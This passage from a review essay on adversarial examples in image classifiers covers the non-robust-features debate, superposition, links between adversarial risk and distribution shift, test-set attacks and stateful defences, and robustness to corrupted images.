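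The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on the paper and published the exchange as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each independently reproduced the wrong-label experiment.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found a problem with the random-target version. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature is unrelated to the new labels before the attack. Afterwards, it is slightly higher in images labelled "cat" and slightly lower in images labelled "dog", so a network can learn the right rule from a robust feature. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features and reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, but 6.81%,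 worse than guessing, when the target was the next class. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% one.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, kept the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. In another test, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled as digits learned to read handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels pass on what the first network had learned, a process known as distillation.

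*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies to the comments on the original paper. It accepts that distillation occurs but argues that this supports the original paper's case. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and a new network trained on that label could then learn the real link between green and frogs. In the same way, the attacked images can pass on only what they contain, so they must contain something useful about real images. This is a good answer, because although Wallace's result makes the original experiment less mysterious, it doesn't explain how an invisible change to a picture of a cat could teach a network about deer unless the change includes some evidence of deer.

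The account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the next-class images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical scans.

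### A dataset of robust features

If networks are fragile because they learn non-robust features, then removing those features from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can remove them directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x, they started with an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x. In symbols, they looked for the image x′ that minimises

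‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂,

where g(x) is the list of numbers in that layer. They gave x′ the label of x. The features that the robust network used now matched the label, while anything left over from the unrelated starting image was useless for predicting it. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network.

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
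|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without any attacked images, but it was far more robust than one trained on the original photographs. Many defences have failed against better attacks, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second type of attack. Its accuracy under the smaller budget levelled off at about 48%.

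The experiment shows that ordinary training does not always produce a fragile network, and that the choice of training images matters. It doesn't provide a defence that takes less computation, because making the images requires adversarially training a robust network first. The new network was also much less robust than that one, partly because of an ordinary distribution shift. Under the smaller budget, its robust accuracy was 62% on new images made with the same filter, but 48% on ordinary test photographs.

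### What counts as a feature?

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is weaker than the experiments. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in linear classifiers that distinguish trucks from frogs. Among the main directions in which the images vary, the fragile ones were not very useful. Goh could make a useful but non-robust feature by adding many fragile ones together, as in the toy example with 10,000 weak features. But a mixture of one robust, useful feature and one fragile, useless feature also met the definition. An attack can reverse this mixture even though its useful part is not fragile.

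Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows such mixtures, but point out that these mixtures cannot explain the next-class experiment. If features were mixed this way, the attacker would have flipped only the useless part, so the new network would have learned to link the useful part with the wrong class.

Nakkiran's more basic objection is that, for any robust feature, we can invent another function that gives the same value on every real image but changes abruptly right next to each one. This function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features under the definition. That makes it harder to distinguish patterns in the data from flaws in the model, because the two functions are identical on real images and differ only off the data manifold. The next-class experiment shows more specifically that some of the changes that fool one network carry information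 that a second network can use to classify real photographs.

### Superficial correlations

In another comment, Justin Gilmer, a co-author of the papers on noise and spheres, and Dan Hendrycks argue that non-robust features are a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accept. Models rely on superficial correlations, which help on data like the training data and fail when conditions change. On this view, an attack is the worst case of such a change. For example, in an artificial version of MNIST, the position of one pixel reveals each digit's label. A network trained on these images does badly when the pixel is removed, because it could predict the labels without learning the digits' shapes.

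Their main example from real images is an experiment by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that give the overall light and dark areas to fine ones that give the smallest details. Yin and colleagues removed all but the finest waves from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on what was left. People can barely see anything in these images unless the contrast is boosted, but the network classified 50% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When they kept only the broadest waves, so that each photograph became a few blobs of colour, a network still scored over 30%.

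This is strong independent evidence for useful patterns that people can't see, because no attacker or earlier network helped make the images. However, adversarial examples can involve broad patterns as well as fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that PGD attacks on an ordinary network were spread evenly across fine and broad waves, and that the network was sensitive to all but the very broadest waves. They use this to explain why compressing images, which removes fine detail, has failed as a defence.

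Engstrom and colleagues welcome the result as further support for their account and agree that small perturbations are a very limited test of robustness. But they think Gilmer and Hendrycks understate how much the account departs from the earlier view. Most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise and attacks as a shortcoming that better models would not have. If fragile patterns help with ordinary images, a model can become more accurate by relying on them more, and ordinary training will not discourage this.

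Later work suggests that "superficial" is a fair description of non-robust features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested these features in systems that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features were much less useful in these systems, while robust features remained useful. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one way of learning. If so, they are real patterns, but they reveal less about what a picture shows than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

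Superficial correlations should also cause some mistakes without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. Any two models make some different mistakes, so these images are weak evidence by themselves, but the paper also presents causal evidence for a mechanism behind the errors.

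The non-robust feature account mostly supports the distribution-shift view about the cause of adversarial examples. In both attacks and ordinary shifts, a pattern that predicted the label in training stops predicting it. But fog or a new camera usually weakens a pattern, whereas an attacker picks whichever patterns the model relies on and alters them to indicate the wrong label. This difference in degree may matter for defence. Even if the two problems share a cause, a method that helps with one may not help with the other. Adversarial training, for instance, discourages non-robust features but makes networks less accurate in fog.

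### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that exploit flaws in a single network. A standard attack on a dog picture, aimed at the class "plane", might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Other networks have learned the same link, so the attack often works on them as well. To avoid such shared patterns, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design on the same data. Each step of the attack then lowered the combined loss

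L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. The result is an image that fools f while the other ten still classify it correctly.

Nakkiran tested whether the attacks also fooled a new network that had not been used to make them, then repeated the next-class training experiment. The last two columns in the table give the accuracy of networks trained on the attacked images. In one column, the correct answer is each test image's true label, and in the other it is the label one class further on.

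| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target nearly every time but almost never fooled other networks. Networks trained on the resulting images learned to call cats "deer", as a person would expect from the labels, and learned nothing useful about the true classes. So at least some adversarial examples do not depend on patterns that other networks share.

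The training result shows that the images lack useful evidence for the target class, but not that they lack non-robust features altogether. Nakkiran's attack also makes the other ten networks classify each image more strongly as its true class, so it may add non-robust evidence for "cat" to a cat labelled "deer". Training on that image would then more firmly teach a new network the wrong rule, that cat features indicate "deer".

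The PGD results also qualify Engstrom and colleagues' claim, in their reply, that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Their evidence is that the new network in the original next-class experiment scored 43.7% with the true labels and only 16.2% with the next-class ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks, the network scored 23.7% with the true labels and 40.4% with the next-class ones. Networks learned something from the invisible changes in both cases, but how much they relied on those changes depended on the attack.

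Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But after Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to bend its decision boundary around individual training images. When Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

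Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also note that the networks trained on black and white squares are fragile only with wrong labels or overfitting. Their main claim is that fixing such bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples, because the non-robust features will remain. Nakkiran's results fit this claim, but also imply that removing non-robust features may leave many bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats "adversarial bugs" as a separate category.

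Nobody has shown what share of the possible attacks on a typical network are bugs, but ordinary PGD seems to exploit useful features much of the time, since its attacks often transfer to other networks. The bugs are evidence against the strongest form of the distribution-shift view, in which every adversarial example exploits a superficial correlation in the data. But they only modestly support the separate-problem view, because overfitting to wrong labels is one of the most common failures in machine learning.

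### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation attributes adversarial examples to how networks store information. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a network represents each property it can detect, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. They also call these properties features, but a feature in this sense need not predict a label. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more features if the directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition.

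The cost of superposition is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

Most pictures contain only a few features at once, so the second term is usually small. But suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with the "guacamole" feature by 0.1. An attacker who raises all of them by 0.01 raises the reading for guacamole by 1, as much as if that feature were fully present. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, with stored features in place of pixels. It also suggests why the attacker's changes look like noise, since the 1,000 features don't have to be related to guacamole.

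Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely present, because they seldom interfere. They trained 30 networks on data in which the features ranged from always present to present 10% of the time. As features became rarer, superposition increased and the networks generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability temporarily fell at a stage when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

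The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few features and should be less accurate when there is more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones. PGD attacks also increased the number of active features in the last stage of an ordinary network from about 126 to 351, although the single-step fast gradient sign method increased it only to 128.

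Gorton and Lewis could think of no reason for the better reconstructions other than reduced superposition. Adversarial training may instead make a network discard fine detail, so its activity becomes simpler and easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their measures are indirect and that they can't say how much of a real network's weakness comes from superposition.

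### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted what the attacks themselves should look like. Their artificial inputs contain several numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. They can therefore recompute the correct answer after any attack, which rules out the objection that the attacker has changed the true class. The network has to squeeze its evidence about k classes through a layer with only m dimensions. If W is the matrix that maps the input to this layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses to read off the original and target classes, the most effective small ℓ2 change is proportional to

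Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

PGD found almost exactly this change. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Between the predicted change and the one PGD found, it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

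The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the input numbers varied independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between neighbouring classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Real images contain many correlations, so separately trained networks may end up with similar interference. Stevinson and colleagues, like Ilyas and colleagues, trace transfer to the data, but they propose a different mechanism.

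Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final classification. An attack that makes a model label a truck as a car also raises or lowers the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. The researchers predicted these changes from the overlaps between the directions that represent each class. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights compressed the classes into fewer effective dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

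In the network with 10 dimensions for 10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted very little about the attacks, so superposition in the final layer can't be the main explanation for adversarial examples in networks like that one. Superposition in earlier layers might still matter, but these measurements did not cover it. The 2-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% clean accuracy compared with 89.3% for the 10-dimensional one.

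Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues' attacks on a linear classifier of 3s and 7s confirm that it isn't necessary. The classifier computes a single score and has no hidden features to overlap, but the attacks still fooled it almost every time.

Superposition supports the distribution-shift view about where adversarial examples lie, but it gives more support to the separate-problem view about what causes them. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks that exploit superposition to leave the data manifold, because real images do not activate features in the necessary combinations. The cause, however, is the way the network packs its features together, and those features need not include any superficial correlation. The harm also depends on an attacker coordinating many small changes.

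Non-robust features and superposition may be parts of one explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. In a small artificial network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. But Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones and set the attack budget at 10% of the average size of the whole input. The attacker could change a weak feature by several times its largest normal value, so the feature was of little use to the network. No one has yet tested whether adversarial training does the same in networks trained on photographs.

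## Does an attacker make the problem different from distribution shift?

Non-robust features and superposition are properties of a model, so they could cause errors whether a harmful change to an input came from an attacker or arose by chance. But an attacker searches for the worst possible change, which rarely arises by chance. The mathematics of distribution shift can describe this search exactly if the attacker stays within a perturbation budget.

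### The worst shift within a budget

Adversarial training is meant to minimise a model's adversarial risk, which is its average loss when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. This risk is defined by changing inputs one at a time, but we can also calculate it by comparing whole distributions.

The Wasserstein-∞ distance between two distributions is the furthest that any point has to move when we turn one distribution into the other as economically as possible. Two distributions are within ε of each other if we can do this without moving any point by more than ε. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that, under mild conditions on the loss L,

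E_P[ max over x′ within ε of x of L(x′, y) ] = max over Q within ε of P of E_Q[ L(x, y) ].

Here P is the data distribution, Q is any other distribution, and every point keeps its label y when it moves. The left side is the adversarial risk, and the right side is the model's risk under the worst distribution shift of size ε. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) contains an earlier proof for a narrower class of losses.

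An example shows how the proof works. Suppose a classifier gets 95 of 100 photographs right, and 40 of those 95 are within ε of a point that it gets wrong. If an attacker moves those 40 photographs to such points, the new distribution is within ε of the old one and has an error rate of 45%. No distribution within ε has a higher error rate, because the remaining 55 photographs are more than ε from any point the classifier gets wrong.

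Adversarial error is therefore a distribution-shift error in a precise sense. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that the result also connects adversarial training to the established field of training models for the worst distribution in a chosen set.

However, the shifts in this set are unusually mild. Fog changes most pixels by far more than 8/255, so a foggy version of CIFAR-10 is nowhere near the clean version by this measure. Other Wasserstein distances limit the average movement instead of the largest, which allows a few images to move a long way. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) uses a distance of this kind to connect the two problems in the other direction. If images have to move by μ on average to produce the new distribution, and the attacker's budget is R, then

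risk on the new distribution ≤ adversarial risk + μ/R.

This holds because at most a share μ/R of the images can move further than R, and the adversarial risk already counts any errors on the rest. If R is 0.5 and the average movement is 0.05, the error rate under the shift is at most 10 percentage points above the adversarial risk. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, which makes μ/R about 11. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in that case. Robustness to small attacks therefore guarantees robustness to small shifts, but most of the shifts people worry about are large.

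### A shift that depends on the model

The equation also leaves out how the shift comes about. Fog is the same for every classifier, but the worst distribution in the equation depends on the classifier, because Pydi and Jog construct it by moving points into that classifier's error set. It therefore also changes when the defender retrains.

An attacker who can respond to the defender's model makes a practical difference. With an ordinary distribution shift, the defender can collect examples of the new data and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues note that this also works against an attacker who has to go first, because an attack that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution. In most research on small changes to inputs, the defender goes first and the attacker responds.

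Data can shift in response to a model even without an attacker. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys cases in which a deployed model changes the data it later receives, as when loan applicants adjust their applications to suit a bank's scoring system. The survey includes adversarial attacks among these cases and treats adversarial training as a standard method for them, in which the defender repeatedly updates the model on data produced in response to it. The distribution-shift view can therefore cover an attacker who responds to the model, but only if it includes shifts that depend on the model, unlike a change of weather or camera.

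Pydi and Jog also prove that, for two classes, the contest between attacker and defender has an equilibrium. The defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses a shifted distribution for each class, and neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Against this ideal classifier, an attacker who has seen the model does no better than one who committed to the right distribution in advance. The attacker's advantage from moving second therefore comes from the gap between the ideal classifier and the ones we can train, which is evidently large for photographs.

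Natural and adversarial shifts also differ in practice. *USAD* (2026) compared batches of attacked CIFAR-10 images with batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. Its statistical tests separated the two almost perfectly, although the attack changed each pixel by at most 4/255. The attack was ordinary PGD, and an attacker who knew about the tests might choose changes that are harder to distinguish from a natural shift.

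Preparing for the worst case can also be wasteful if real shifts seldom resemble it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) shows that training against the worst distribution within a given distance can reduce performance when the actual shift goes in another direction. A defence against attackers may therefore be a poor choice for someone who expects only natural shifts, such as fog.

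### Finding one mistake and repeating it

The attacks discussed so far start from a randomly chosen image. Robust accuracy assumes the worst change to each starting image, then averages over those images. Goodfellow argues in the 2019 research agenda that real attackers often choose the starting image too, and then need only one that fools the model. They can use it repeatedly, which breaks the assumption that inputs are independent.

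The test set attack, in which the attacker repeats the first ordinary image that the classifier gets wrong, shows how much damage this can do. If the classifier's natural error rate is r, finding that image takes 1/r tries on average. Over m inputs, Goodfellow estimates the error rate under attack as

(m − 1/r) / m.

With a natural error rate of 2% and 10,000 inputs, the error rate under attack is 99.5%. It approaches 100% as the attack continues, however small the natural error rate is.

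Goodfellow calculates that the natural error rate, r, must be roughly 1 in 10,000 to keep the error rate under attack down to 5% over 10,000 inputs. This estimate is too optimistic because the formula uses the average length of the search, and an attacker who happens to find an error early does a lot of damage. If we average over all possible searches, a natural error rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an error rate under attack of about 37%. Keeping it to 5% requires a natural error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

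The correction strengthens Goodfellow's conclusion that better accuracy can't solve the problem. Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes, and Goodfellow thinks this unavoidable error rate is well above 1 in 10,000 for many tasks. Mistakes on truly ambiguous images may do little harm, but current classifiers also make plenty of clear mistakes, and an attacker needs only one.

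Robustness to distribution shift doesn't help either, because the usual defences leave some mistakes on unaltered images and often add more. The test set attack needs about 200 tries against the best standard CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, but only about 16 against the most robust one. Across 10,000 inputs, the attack raises the error rate to 98% for the standard model and 99.9% for the robust one.

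Goodfellow considers two other fixed defences. A classifier could answer at random according to fixed probabilities, so that a mistake doesn't always repeat. The attacker then looks for an image whose correct label isn't the most probable answer, and the classifier gets that image wrong at least half the time. A classifier could also decline to answer when it is unsure. This lowers the rate of mistakes, but the attack still works unless the rate falls to zero.

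The attack is weaker if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. With ten classes, a specific error is roughly a tenth as common as errors overall, so at a 2% error rate the search takes about 500 tries instead of 50. A speech recognition system can output so many sentences that waiting for a particular wrong one is hopeless.

After the attacker's search, every input is a copy of one image, so we could describe the repeated mistake as the result of an extreme distribution shift towards a single point. The difference from ordinary shift is again that the attacker uses the model's answers to choose the shift. A security camera that happens to face a confusing shop sign might also make the same mistake all day, but nobody put the sign there because the camera misread it. Pydi and Jog's equation doesn't cover the attacker's shift, because turning thousands of different photographs into copies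 of one would move most of them by far more than ε.

### Fewer mistakes or a moving target?

Goodfellow concludes that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" and that a successful defence will need a model that keeps changing while in use. The simplest example is a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer when it sees one again. The attacker can then exploit each mistake only once, so the error rate under the test set attack is no higher than the natural 2%. No fixed classifier that makes errors can keep its error rate this low over a long attack.

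Goodfellow offers the memory defence only as a demonstration, and it has obvious weaknesses. Two people may receive the same email and both ask whether it is spam. An attacker can add a little noise to each copy of an input so that no two match. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect different mistakes in advance. At a 2% error rate, checking 500,000 images would yield about 10,000 mistakes, and the attacker could then submit only those images, so that the classifier gets every one wrong without seeing any twice. Goodfellow hopes for a better defence that changes unpredictably, so that the attacker's copy soon goes out of date.

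Gilmer and colleagues, who first described the test set attack, drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. They recommend reducing errors both on ordinary images and across the wider space of possible inputs. They suggest measuring progress by testing models on kinds of random change that the designers left out of training. They consider this more reliable than trying to measure the worst case, which has misled many designers.

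Goodfellow, writing separately in the same paper, objects that the volume of the error set usually doesn't matter. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered image from each original. These isolated points have no volume, but an undefended model misclassifies most of them, and an attacker knows where to find them.

Which advice is better depends largely on how many tries an attacker gets. If a system blocks anyone after 20 attempts, an attacker has a 33% chance of finding a mistake in time at an error rate of 2%, but only a 4% chance at 0.2%, so reducing errors is very effective. Goodfellow's example of a face recognition gate is similar, because a guard may arrest someone who keeps coming back in different glasses. But someone trying to get a fake video past a detector can upload thousands of versions from anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass, and the detector's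 approval would even make that fake more believable. Reducing errors tenfold then only makes the search ten times longer.

The two approaches also work well together. Goodfellow suggests limiting queries so that a changing model has time to lose its weaknesses before attackers find them. That limit would be more effective if the model made fewer errors.

### Changing models in practice

The closest successors to the memory defence look for inputs that are similar, rather than identical, to earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) keeps a history of queries to detect an attack while the attacker is still constructing it. An attacker who can't see the model's parameters usually has to estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different versions of one image, and these stand out in the history. The paper also introduces query blinding,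 a type of attack designed to evade this kind of detection.

One early system, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes later attacks that adjust the size and direction of each step to keep the queries just different enough to avoid detection. It adds that harmless queries can also be similar enough to raise false alarms. *MalProtect* (2023) reports that malware evaded most earlier defences of this type more than 60% of the time, but evaded its own system, which looks for more than similarity, at most about 18% of the time. Designers' own tests have often been too favourable, so the 18% figure needs independent attacks to confirm it.

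A history of queries is also useless if the attacker develops the attack on other models. Regularly replacing the model does not solve this if each replacement is trained on the same data, because retraining changes too little of what the model gets wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that retraining with different random starting values does not stop attacks from transferring. An attacker who trained several similar models and fooled them all at once did nearly as well as one with direct access to the target.

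Other defences adjust the model or the input each time they receive an image. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) argues that this lets the defender act last, after the attacker has finished. Its method beat the AutoAttack leaderboard by more than 15 points. However, AutoAttack was designed for fixed models, so a high score is weak evidence that an adaptive model is robust.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine defences of this general type with attacks suited to each. All nine were less robust than their designers had reported, and four made an already robust model slightly worse. One had a reported robust accuracy of 57.76% on CIFAR-10. Its designers had run AutoAttack on the underlying fixed model and passed the resulting images to the full defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it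 fails, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. With properly attacked images, accuracy was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the fixed model alone. The largest real gain came from another defence, which raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%. That is well below what adversarial training achieves, and the defence took 176 times as long to classify an image.

These failures aren't direct evidence against Goodfellow's proposal. Most of the nine defences are slower than ordinary fixed models, but they are still fixed in the sense that they apply the same procedure to each image from scratch. An image that fools one of them once will therefore probably fool it again.

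Learning from the inputs it receives exposes a model to a new risk, because the attacker supplies some of those inputs. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies attackers who exploit the model's updates to make it give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular trigger. The attack is hard to notice because the model behaves normally on all other inputs.

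Theoretical results are more encouraging. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) considers a stream of inputs in which some come from a fixed distribution and an attacker chooses the rest. For each input, the learner either predicts a label or abstains, then sees the correct label. Its error counts every wrong prediction and every abstention on an input from the fixed distribution, but not abstentions on the attacker's inputs.

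Suppose patients are ill if a test result exceeds some unknown threshold, and the learner has narrowed the threshold to between 0.4 and 0.6. Ordinary patients may rarely fall in this gap, but an attacker can choose a patient inside it every time. The learner can then make an unlimited number of mistakes if it must always answer. It avoids these mistakes if it declines to answer inside the gap, and each correct label it then sees narrows the gap.

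Goel and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its total error over T inputs is at most of order

d² log T,

however many of the inputs come from the attacker. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of possible classifiers is, and equals 1 for the threshold. Because of the logarithm, going from ten thousand inputs to a hundred million only doubles the bound. This supports Goodfellow's idea that a learner which changes and can decline to answer escapes the limits of a fixed one. But the theorem assumes that one of the possible classifiers is perfect, and d is enormous for deep networks, so it gives no useful guarantee for image classifiers.

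Practical defences that change while in use are still an open problem, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). One of several obstacles it lists is that defenders often learn too late whether an attack succeeded.

### Does a full solution require perfect accuracy?

If an attacker needs only one mistake, perhaps only a perfect model would solve the problem. John_Maxwell (2019) makes this argument in *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and concludes that research on adversarial examples is overrated. Suppose your model is 99% accurate, and an attacker has another model that is 99.9% accurate and makes unrelated errors. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two models disagree. Your model is wrong in about 10 out of 11 of these cases. John_Maxwell infers that solving adversarial examples is essentially the same as getting 100% accuracy on every problem,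 which would be "a bit like solving AGI".

The figure of 10 in 11 is correct for two classes, because your model alone is wrong on about 1% of inputs and the attacker's alone on about 0.1%. The assumption of unrelated errors looks doubtful, since different models often make the same mistakes, but the argument only requires the attacker's model to be more accurate than yours. If the attacker's model is wrong only on inputs that yours also gets wrong, the models disagree on 0.9% of inputs instead of 1.1%, and your model is wrong every time they disagree.

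That requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. If the attacker's model is no better than yours, a disagreement is your model's mistake only half the time, and disagreements are rare when both models make the same errors. The accuracy figures also apply only to ordinary inputs. If the attacker searches among altered or strange images, the better model may no longer be 99.9% accurate, which would invalidate the calculation. On ordinary inputs, the method is the test set attack with a second model checking the answers, though a person could check them too.

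In a comment on the post, Gurkenglas objects that the argument also applies to errors that aren't adversarial examples. A detector that mistakes close-ups of the sun for cats is worse than a perfect one, but those close-ups aren't adversarial examples, because they are far from any image an attacker would be likely to start from. John_Maxwell replies that they do count under the broad definition of an adversarial example.

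Both are right under their own definitions. Under the broad one, a model with any errors almost automatically has adversarial examples, so eliminating them requires perfect accuracy. Under the narrow one, a model can make mistakes far from the images it gets right and still resist every small change to those images. The adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues came fairly close to this. It made more ordinary mistakes than a standard network but was much harder to fool with small changes. Even perfect accuracy on ordinary images isn't always enough to prevent adversarial errors. Pydi and Jog note that if two classes come within 2ε of each other, even the best possible classifier has some adversarial risk, because an attacker can move images from both classes to the same point.

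The argument also leaves out how much easier some imperfect models are to attack than others. Against an undefended classifier, an attacker can start from almost any picture and succeed within a few gradient steps. Against a classifier whose only weakness is a 1% error rate on unaltered images, the attacker has to try about 100 pictures to find one that is misclassified. An attacker who needs a particular photograph to be misclassified will usually fail.

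## Does protection against one kind of change carry over to another?

According to Claim C, adversarial examples and ordinary distribution shift have the same cause and solution. If so, a network trained to resist attacks should also handle noise, fog and unfamiliar photographs better. Many researchers have tested this, and the results depend heavily on the kind of change.

### Noise, fog and contrast

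Ford and colleagues, who had argued that a nearly flat decision boundary links noise errors to adversarial examples, tested four networks on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity. One network was trained normally, and another was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The other two were trained on images with Gaussian noise, with σ varying up to 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other.

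| Network | Average over all damage except Gaussian noise | Shot noise, all levels | Severest loss of contrast | Severest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 80.9% | 82.8% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Trained on noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Trained on noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 18.0% | 24.0% |

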